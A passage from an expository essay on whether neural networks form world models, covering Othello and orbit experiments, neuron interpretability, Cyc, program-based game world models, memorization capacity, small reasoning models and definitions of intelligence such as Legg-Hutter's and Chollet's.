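The training routes seem to have mattered more than the size of the network. The networks trained on random routes and on routes with traffic both had 1.5 billion parameters, but only the one trained on random routes could handle detours. It was also trained on about three times as many routes, which may have helped. The rest of the difference is probably because random routes include turns that an efficient driver never makes. Othello-GPT showed a similar pattern. The version trained on random games passed the same tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while a version trained on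 championship games failed. The amount of training data may again explain part of the difference, because there were 20 million random games and only about 110,000 championship games.

If purposeful experience tends to produce patchy models, people's models may be patchy for the same reason. Someone who drives to work by the same route every day gets little practice with the streets on either side. But people also explore, get lost and ask for directions, so their experience is broader than a list of shortest routes.

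Vafa and colleagues found related failures in general language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all three people's seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not describe what current models can do.

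### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His finding could be used to predict the planets' positions, but not what would happen in a different physical situation. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of force and motion that also apply to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned something like Newton's laws.

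Researchers simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer on the sequences of positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on the planet at each point. A network that already represented force should have needed only a few examples to predict the rest, but this one predicted them poorly. When the researchers searched for formulas that matched its force predictions, they found nonsensical laws of gravity that differed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a compact world model.

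The same method works for games. An experimenter can randomly assign a 0 or a 1 to every Othello position, train the network on a few of these labels, and see how it labels other games. If the network represents the board, two games that reach the same position should get the same label. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. That is enough to predict one legal move, but it does not identify the board, because many different boards allow the same moves.

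This test measures how a network handles a new task, so it can miss some of what the network contains. A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activity, and that activity affects its moves, but further training may make little use of the information. The orbit network also never had to calculate a force during its original training. As Nayebi pointed out about theorems on agents, nothing guarantees that a learner will make distinctions that its tasks never test.

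In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a different result by changing how the network learns. They had it predict positions as continuous numbers, so that nearby positions would count as similar. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. With these changes, the transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force.

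A little arithmetic suggests why a shorter memory would help. A network that can see a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it and continue the curve. With only the last two positions, it needs something like

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)²,

where xₜ is the present position, Δt is the time between positions, and *a* is the acceleration. If a planet's coordinate has gone from 10 to 12, it would reach 14 next if no force acted on it. Any difference from 14 comes from the acceleration, which for a planet of known mass amounts to knowing the force.

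The result shows that the earlier failure was not a limit of transformers in general. It is weaker evidence about what they learn without help, because Liu and colleagues knew which laws they were looking for and chose restrictions that suited them. A short memory works for a planet because its present position and velocity contain everything relevant about its past, but it would hinder a courier who has to remember an address from an hour ago. The ellipses also show that a network can have a compact model of its data without having the most general one, since Kepler's laws are short and are not a set of unrelated heuristics.

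### Fractured representations and readable neurons

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce networks with a disorderly internal structure, even when their outputs are right. It calls a representation fractured if the network splits what should be one piece of knowledge into separate, partly redundant pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. The evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Networks evolved through an open-ended search were far more orderly inside than networks trained in the standard way to draw the same pictures. Extending this result to language models is a large step, and the paper presents the idea as a hypothesis.

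In late 2026, researchers studied language models one neuron at a time. A neuron in an artificial network combines its inputs into a single number. Many researchers had thought neurons were a poor place to look for meaning, because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

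In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition. In Cammarata's account, the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Other neurons start with one function and extend it during training. One language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letter sequence.

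Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that other engineers had developed to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the improved network, which had the same size and training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

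Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron outputs in the chosen sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, and a separate model given only a description could tell passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a model's computations through its neurons needs no more units than tracing them through features that another network has to learn.

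Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to a model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote a Gospel. The questions have little in common except their answers, "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

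Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times reports another worry, that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything, including what it does in combination with other neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns against comparing the new 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project could interpret in 2023, because the earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, an older model. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, so better tools and looser standards account for much of the difference.

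If these findings hold, they are evidence against the claim that representations are badly entangled. They are weaker evidence against fracture, because a network may spread one piece of knowledge over many neurons even if each neuron has only one function. Shone and Dunlap found, for example, that researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A network built from hundreds of separate Othello rules could likewise have a readable rule in every neuron.

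A network with readable neurons can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This implies that the largest model has about 1.3 million neurons. If describing each one took 50 characters, or 400 bits, the full list would take more than 500 million bits, about half of Landauer's estimate for what a person remembers. The list would still not be enough to rebuild the network, because it would leave out how strongly the neurons affect one another.

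### Readable thoughts in a large model

The Othello, Manhattan and orbit networks were research models that each learned from one kind of sequence, so their failures are weak evidence of how coherent the largest current language models are. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in 2026, studies a model built for public use, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in each layer changes the model's chance of producing a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to find activity that makes a word more likely across contexts.

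When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word was in the request or the answer. Only a few such concepts are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The model seems to reason with a small, changing set of concepts, while much more of its processing happens outside that set.

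People likewise reason with a few things at a time and can report only part of what they know. However, the lens picks out concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss others. A short list of active concepts also does not show how the model arrived at them.

### Incoherence in networks and in people

People would fail some of the tests that these networks failed. Participants in Warren's wormhole maze took shortcuts that no consistent map allows, and most of those who watched the cannonball clips gave probabilities that cannot all be right. Nobody concludes that these people had no model of the maze or of moving objects, so an impossible street in a network's implied map is not enough to show that the network has no world model. The extraction theorem of Richens and colleagues also allows for errors in the model.

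How a learner copes with a change is more informative than whether all its answers agree. Most drivers who meet a closed road can find another way, but the network trained on shortest routes usually could not recover when one turn in ten went wrong. The difference is real, but the comparison is unfair because a driver can read street signs and look down the next road, while the network had only its list of directions.

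The findings about neurons are harder to carry over to brains. UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile* reports that Columbia University researchers analysed recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex, all made during the same task. Most neurons responded to more than one kind of information, such as an object's colour and its shape, although specialised cells were more common in areas that receive signals from the senses. Some of this mixing might look simpler if researchers knew what each cell contributed to the animal's behaviour, as with the "John" neuron. Shone and Dunlap could check a neuron's contribution by switching it off or moving its output to another layer and running the same text again, but nobody can replay a moment in a mouse's life with only one cell changed.

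## Systems that keep a model or a reasoning core apart from stored facts

A brain or a trained network stores everything it has learned in the same connections, so it is hard to tell its model of the world apart from the particular facts it has learned. Engineers can instead build a small model or reasoning program, give it a separate store of facts, and see how well the combination works and how large each part has to be.

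### Cyc and the writing down of common sense

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described two obstacles to building large intelligent programs, which failed on problems their builders had not foreseen and took too much labour to write. Lenat's team hoped a shared store of general knowledge would help with both.

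Cyc stores facts as assertions in a logical language, and separate programs, called inference engines, work out what follows from them. Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts Cyc needed: people must be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books leave such facts out because writers assume every reader knows them. Lenat expected that about a million hand-written assertions would let Cyc understand enough to learn the rest by reading.

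The first plan for Cyc was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. At about one person-day per article, this would have taken roughly 150 person-years. By 1986 Lenat's estimate had risen to at least 1,000 person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the eventual totals from an essay by Yuxi Liu: about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc never reached the stage of teaching itself, although Lenat repeatedly predicted that it soon would.

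Cyc's 30 million assertions are ten times Cherniak's count of all the items a person knows. Even at 100 bits each, they would take 3 billion bits, three times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. Around 2001, Lenat expected that matching a typical person would take 100 million assertions. Cyc's total includes specialised entries for business customers, so it doesn't measure the description length of common sense. But in forty years the project did not find a small set of principles from which the rest followed.

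MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use. Businesses paid for it, mainly to search and combine their data, which other companies' software could also do.

People disagree about why Cyc went no further. In *Logic, Math and AI*, Stephen Wolfram agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but thinks logic alone was too narrow a framework for it. Cyc's history gives this view some support. General logical reasoning over the knowledge base was too slow, so the team wrote special-purpose inference engines, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,000. Lenat and colleagues had also planned from the start to put methods of reasoning into the knowledge base along with the facts. Cyc therefore never had a small, general reasoner working on a passive store of facts.

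The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos faults Cyc for always needing more entries and being unable to learn by itself. On his account, Cyc lacked a learning rule. Gary Marcus is more sympathetic. In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, he credits Lenat with the first really determined attempt to make symbolic AI work. Marcus has long argued that AI needs both symbols and neural networks.

Outsiders could not easily test these explanations, because Cycorp, the company that took over the project, published little and did not enter Cyc in public benchmarks. According to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), researchers have still not settled whether Cyc is necessary, a question Lenat posed in 1995. Part of the answer is now known, because language models learned a great deal of common sense from text without the million hand-written assertions that Lenat thought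 a machine would need first. These models might still benefit from a store of knowledge that people can inspect and correct.

### World models written as many small programs

Language models can also write explicit models themselves. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used one to build world models of Atari video games out of hundreds of short programs, each representing one causal law. The system, also called PoE-World, works as follows:

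1. A detector turns each frame of a short demonstration, fewer than 1,000 frames long, into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities.
2. A language model receives a few frames and actions at a time and writes short Python programs that could explain the changes. One might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 if the player is on a platform and the action is "left". Another might make the player die on touching a skull.
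3. The system converts each program's output into probabilities. The value that the program sets gets most of the probability, and every alternative gets a little. If a program doesn't mention some property of an object, all values of that property are equally likely.
4. The system combines the programs by multiplying their probabilities, after raising each to a power that serves as the program's weight. It chooses the weights that make the recorded frames most probable.
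5. It deletes programs with very low weights, and repeats the process when the player has new experience.

In symbols, the probability of a possible next value *v* is proportional to

p₁(v)^θ₁ × p₂(v)^θ₂ × p₃(v)^θ₃ × …,

where pᵢ is the probability from program *i* and θᵢ is its weight. Suppose a player next to a wall presses "left", and the possible velocities are −2, 0 and 2. The program for "left" gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A program for walls gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the weights are 1 and 2, the products are 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001, so the combined model gives an 88% chance that the player stays put. A program with a weight of zero has no effect, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1.

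Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on versions of both with more objects or a new layout. They gave its world model to a planning program and compared the results with those of WorldCoder, which has a language model write one program for the whole game, and PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error without a world model. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player scores only by reaching a key.

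| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less experience than PPO, and its laws still worked when the objects were rearranged. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the key even though the demonstration included no scoring. But it lost badly at Pong, and in a separate test its planning succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts at Montezuma's Revenge. It predicted the next frame of that game completely correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

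PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge is better than WorldCoder's, but it has more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100 and wrongly lets the player fly. At 400 bits a line, 4,000 lines is about 1.6 million bits. The original game cartridge held 8 kilobytes, or about 65,000 bits, including the pictures and every room. PoE-World's model is therefore far from the shortest description of the game, although each of its laws is readable on its own.

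### Learning the rules in one life

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, used a harder game and gave their system, OneLife, less help. In the game, Crafter-OO, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, and fights zombies that move partly at random. OneLife learns from a single episode and receives no score. A language model plays the game with instructions to discover how it works. The model has general knowledge that such games contain hostile creatures and materials for tools, but Khan and colleagues do not give it this game's rules.

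OneLife then compares each recorded state of the game with the next and lists everything that changed. For each change, a language model writes a law with a condition and an effect. A law about zombies, for example, applies only when a zombie is present and gives probabilities for the zombie's next position. A fight may produce one law for the player's loss of health and another for the zombie's movement. OneLife fits weights to the laws much as PoE-World does, but it uses a zombie's movement to adjust only the laws that predict that movement. Laws that predict badly end up with weights near zero.

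To test the result, Khan and colleagues had each model rank 7 to 11 candidate next states. One was the true state, and the others broke a rule, for example by giving the player a pickaxe without the materials to make one. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when PoE-World's method fitted the weights to the same laws and 8.5% for guessing. OneLife beat PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still usually ranked an impossible state first.

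Khan and colleagues also used the learned model to choose between two plans in each of three situations. In one, a weakened player could fight two zombies or first collect wood and make a sword. The model picked the better plan every time, and some plans took more than 30 steps. This is encouraging, although guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

Both kinds of game are very different from ordinary life. Crafter-OO gives the learner a complete written list of objects and their properties. The researchers had to adapt PoE-World's object detector by hand to each of its two games. People wrote the rules of these games as fairly short programs, so a short model was certain to exist. There is no such guarantee for a kitchen, where the learner also gets no labelled list of objects.

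The learners are not compact either, because each relies on a language model trained on text about things like games, walls and zombies. That general knowledge helps it guess sensible laws from a few examples. The finished laws form a world model that can run without the language model, but these systems need the general knowledge to build that world model.

### How many facts fit in a network

Neural networks store facts in their parameters, so anyone who wants to move the facts elsewhere needs to know how much space they take up. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). They invented biographies for large numbers of people, choosing each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they knew how many bits of information the facts contained. They then trained language models on the biographies and calculated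 how many bits each model had stored from how much it reduced the uncertainty about the facts. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

John Morris and colleagues found in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, then measured how many bits they could save by using a model's predictions to record the strings. The saving grew with the number of training strings, then levelled off when the model was full. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only slightly. This result doesn't conflict with the 2-bit figure, which is for facts a model can supply about a named person rather than for reproducing sequences.

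At 3.6 bits per parameter, Landauer's 10⁹ bits would fit in about 280 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, they would need 500 million, and Smith's correction would multiply either number by ten. These networks are small for language models, but a network filled with facts would have no capacity left for skills or anything else. It would also need many exposures to each fact, whereas Standing's students saw each photograph only once.

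### A small network with a large memory bank

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) separates common knowledge from rare facts. A small language model, called the anchor, processes every piece of text. A much larger bank of parameters holds knowledge about particular subjects, and the system adds only a small part of it to the anchor at a time.

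To decide which documents train which parameters, the researchers sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by similarity, then split each group into 16 again, for four levels in all. A group can have its own block of parameters. During training, a document about chemistry changes the anchor and the blocks for its groups, but not the blocks for cookery or football. Given a question, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds the corresponding blocks to the anchor.

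The main experiments used anchors of three sizes. As a control, the researchers also trained a fixed block the same size as the fetched blocks and used it for every question. The tests of common knowledge mostly involve understanding a supplied passage or working out what a pronoun refers to. The tests of specific knowledge include trivia and school science.

| Anchor parameters | Parameters fetched | Parameters in bank | Specific knowledge: fixed block | Specific knowledge: fetched blocks | Common knowledge: fixed block | Common knowledge: fetched blocks |
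|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 35.7% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 41.8% | 45.9% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 51.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Removing the fetched blocks lowered scores by about 4 points on specific knowledge and less than 1 point on common knowledge. The separation is clearest for facts that rarely appear in the training text. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for only 17% of the least-mentioned elements, compared with 83% with memory. In the 410-million-parameter system, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank reduced accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%.

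Moving rare facts out of the anchor may improve its common knowledge. The anchor and fixed block scored 55.5% on common knowledge, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary 410-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. But the anchor and block together had 50 million more parameters than the ordinary model, and Pouransari and colleagues call the result preliminary.

The anchor itself still holds many facts. The largest one scored 51.3% on specific knowledge with only a fixed block. The bank was also more useful when added to an already trained anchor. For the 160-million-parameter anchor, this gave better results than training both together from the start on the same total amount of text. Pouransari and colleagues leave improvements in the anchor's reasoning to future work, so their results are mainly about separating rare knowledge from common knowledge.

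Looking facts up in text worked less well than the memory bank in these experiments. Wikipedia passages raised the smallest anchor's score on specific knowledge from 32.8% to 35.0%, while the memory bank raised it to 38.4%. The passages also slightly lowered its score on common knowledge. A model this small may not be good at using the passages it is given. The researchers note that a more sophisticated look-up system could do better with models trained to follow instructions, and that look-up and memory banks can work together.

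### Tiny networks and their puzzles

Other researchers have tried to shrink the part that reasons. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million parameters. It makes up for its size by running the same small network many times. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of intermediate numbers. In each round, it updates the numbers several times and then uses them to revise the draft.

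Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM on ARC puzzles, which François Chollet designed to measure how well a solver learns a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. TRM solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version. In October 2025, these scores were higher than those of several language models with thousands of times as many parameters. An earlier, larger model of the same kind, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), had scored about 40% and 5%.

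TRM needs knowledge of the puzzles, though not of the world in general. Its training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers, along with up to a thousand variants of each puzzle with the colours changed or the grid turned. It also learned a separate label of 512 numbers for every variant. The labels for several hundred puzzles total more than 400 million numbers, which are not included in the figure of 7 million. A later analysis, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that TRM solved no puzzles when it received a blank or random label instead of the right one. TRM's small core therefore depends on a store many times its size, although much of that store may be redundant because the variants are so similar.

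### From puzzles to language

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) applied HRM's design to language. The model has a billion parameters, divided between a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state three times, then the slow module updates once, and this cycle runs twice before the model predicts a word. This takes about four times as much computation as running through the same parameters once.

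Most language models learn by predicting every word in a large collection of text. HRM-Text trained only on instructions and answers, and learned only from predicting the answers. Its training data contained 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words), not counting repeats, compared with trillions for most competing models. Training took 46 hours and cost about $1,500. The table compares HRM-Text with other open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on two mathematics tests.

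| Model | Parameters | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 58.0% | 77.7% | 48.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2 billion | 64.5% | 53.0% | 34.2% |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 65.8% | 75.5% | 40.0% |

HRM-Text led on mathematics but not on the exam, which depends more on facts. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a compact network can learn to reason without memorising as much as usual. They suggest pairing such a network with a separate store of knowledge, which HRM-Text does not yet have.

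Their own control experiment makes the separation look less clear. They trained an ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters, kind of data and amount of computation. HRM's design scored 7.8 points higher than this Transformer on MATH and 7.6 points higher on MMLU. MMLU also requires reasoning, which may explain part of that gain. Still, the design seems to have improved the model in general, not just its reasoning.

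HRM-Text also had many facts to learn from, since the collection from which Wang and colleagues drew its training data included 21.7 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia articles. Much larger models had written many of the mathematics answers, so the $1,500 did not cover the full cost of learning to reason. Although HRM-Text is small for a language model, a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, more than three times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers.

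The same experiments included versions of TRM with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. The smaller version scored about as well as an HRM of the same size but needed twice the computation, and the larger version was unstable in training. Wang and colleagues did not try to model language with a network anywhere near as small as 7 million parameters.

### The cognitive core

In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed that developers aim for a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for ability. It might not have the date William the Conqueror's reign ended stored, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look up the date. In an interview that October, Karpathy said that memorising too much may hold language models back, since people's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns.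 He guessed that a core of about a billion parameters might eventually be enough for a good conversation.

Vague recognition takes little storage. In theory, a program that recognises a million names, and mistakes only 1% of unfamiliar names for familiar ones, needs about 6.6 bits per name (log₂ 100), or 6.6 million bits in all. That is less than a hundredth of Landauer's total. Knowing when a fact matters is harder. The nurse with the confused patient could look up whether the monitor by the bed tends to read low, but only after suspecting the monitor, and such suspicions come from already knowing a lot about monitors and patients.

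Researchers can test the proposal by removing knowledge from a working model. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Tian Jin and colleagues shrank models by deleting parameters or by training smaller versions. Cutting more than about 30% of the parameters markedly worsened recall of facts, but models could lose 60 to 70% and still make good use of information supplied in the prompt. According to Pouransari and colleagues, Samy Jelassi and colleagues found in 2024 that giving a model more sub-networks, while using the same number at a time, kept improving its memory after its reasoning had levelled off.

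In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire took a more selective approach, removing only the components of a model's parameters that seemed to serve a few particular texts. The model almost stopped reciting passages from its training data, but it could still solve logic problems and answer questions about a passage it was given nearly as well as before. It became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. Arithmetic may depend partly on memorised results, as it does for people who know their times tables, or on narrow procedures that the removal also damaged.

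Engineers have separated rare facts from a network's other abilities with little harm to those abilities, and sometimes a benefit, but they have not separated reasoning from common knowledge. The anchors, HRM-Text and the models that write laws for games all learned from broad collections of human text. TRM did not, and it can solve only the kinds of puzzle it trained on. A core that reasons about everyday matters may need much of the common knowledge that Cyc's developers tried to write down, even if it can look up rare facts such as the date of William the Conqueror's death.

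## What definitions of intelligence and world model should count

Engineers have not separated reasoning from common knowledge, so it matters which of the two a definition of intelligence counts. Suppose two people learn equally quickly, but one has practised medicine for thirty years and the other started training last week. A sick person would choose the experienced doctor, but that doesn't settle which of them is more intelligent. Psychologists often use Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. The two have equal fluid intelligence, but the doctor has far more crystallized intelligence. AI researchers have wanted a single definition that also covers machines, and the two best-known ones treat the doctor's knowledge quite differently.

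### Reward in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed definitions that psychologists had proposed and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula. An environment is any program that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, and no environment can pay out more than 1 in total. The agent's intelligence is

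Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the environment's description length. The sum covers every environment that a computer could run. As in Solomonoff's method, each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. A perfect result adds about a thousandth to the score in a 10-bit environment and about a millionth in a 20-bit one.

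Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward.

The doctor's knowledge counts for almost nothing for the same reason. Even if a hospital took only 1,000 bits to describe, perfect success there would add no more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the doctor's score. Habits that help in very simple environments, such as noticing that two actions are rewarded alternately, count for far more, and the novice has those too. Legg and Hutter accept this result, writing that solving a hard problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". But their formula doesn't separate experience from intelligence. It treats whatever an agent knows at the start as part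 of the agent, and it gives the doctor's knowledge little weight only because hospitals are complicated.

This makes the score depend heavily on the programming language used to measure description length. The choice of language hardly matters when describing a brain, but here a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. A language with a short built-in command for "hospital" would give medical knowledge a lot of weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones.

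People might not do well on this measure. Legg and Hutter concede that the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and that some machine-learning programs might score as high as people. The measure also places no limits on an agent's inner workings, so the agent doesn't have to be compact. An enormous look-up table listing a good action for every history could score close to the maximum.

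### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet set out a rival definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. On his definition, an intelligent system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills efficiently. For each task, the formula multiplies the value of reaching a given level of skill by the average of

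generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

All three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction that the learner's starting state already supplies. Experience is the fraction the learner gains from new, relevant information during training. Generalization difficulty is the fraction still missing given both the learner's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

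Suppose a new disease reaches the hospital, and the shortest program that diagnoses it well takes 1,000 bits. The novice might start with 100 of those bits and need 500 bits of experience, with a generalization difficulty of 400 bits. The novice's score is then 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The doctor might start with 800 bits and need 100 bits of experience, with a generalization difficulty of 100 bits, for a score of 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.11. Both learn to diagnose the disease equally well, and the doctor needs fewer patients to do so, but the novice's score is six times as high.

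If the comparison started before either had learned any medicine, they would score the same, since they learn equally quickly. The result therefore depends on when the measurement begins. Chollet intends relevant knowledge to lower the score, because he regards skill as a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. But knowledge that doesn't help with the task hardly affects the score. Knowing street names doesn't lower the doctor's score, and having memorised French verbs doesn't lower a language model's. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's doesn't favour small minds.

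Chollet also gives a reason for storing more than the shortest rule that fits the past. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been labeled "false", so the example doesn't prove that keeping past examples is always better. It does show that compressing the past as far as possible can discard information that a learner will need later, as with the cold water in the coffee pot.

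Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a chosen range of tasks, and he chooses those that matter to people. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. In the ordinary sense, the doctor's thirty years of learning do seem to count for something.

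### What the ARC-AGI results show

Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, put his definition into practice. (They have no connection with the Alignment Research Center.) They assume only what young children know, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers, and that some things pursue goals. The third version replaces puzzles with games on a grid. Players receive no instructions and must work out the rules and the aim for themselves. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for GPT-6.2, an OpenAI model:

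| Version | Earlier result | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, competition winner in 2020 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, competition winner in 2025 | 95.8% |
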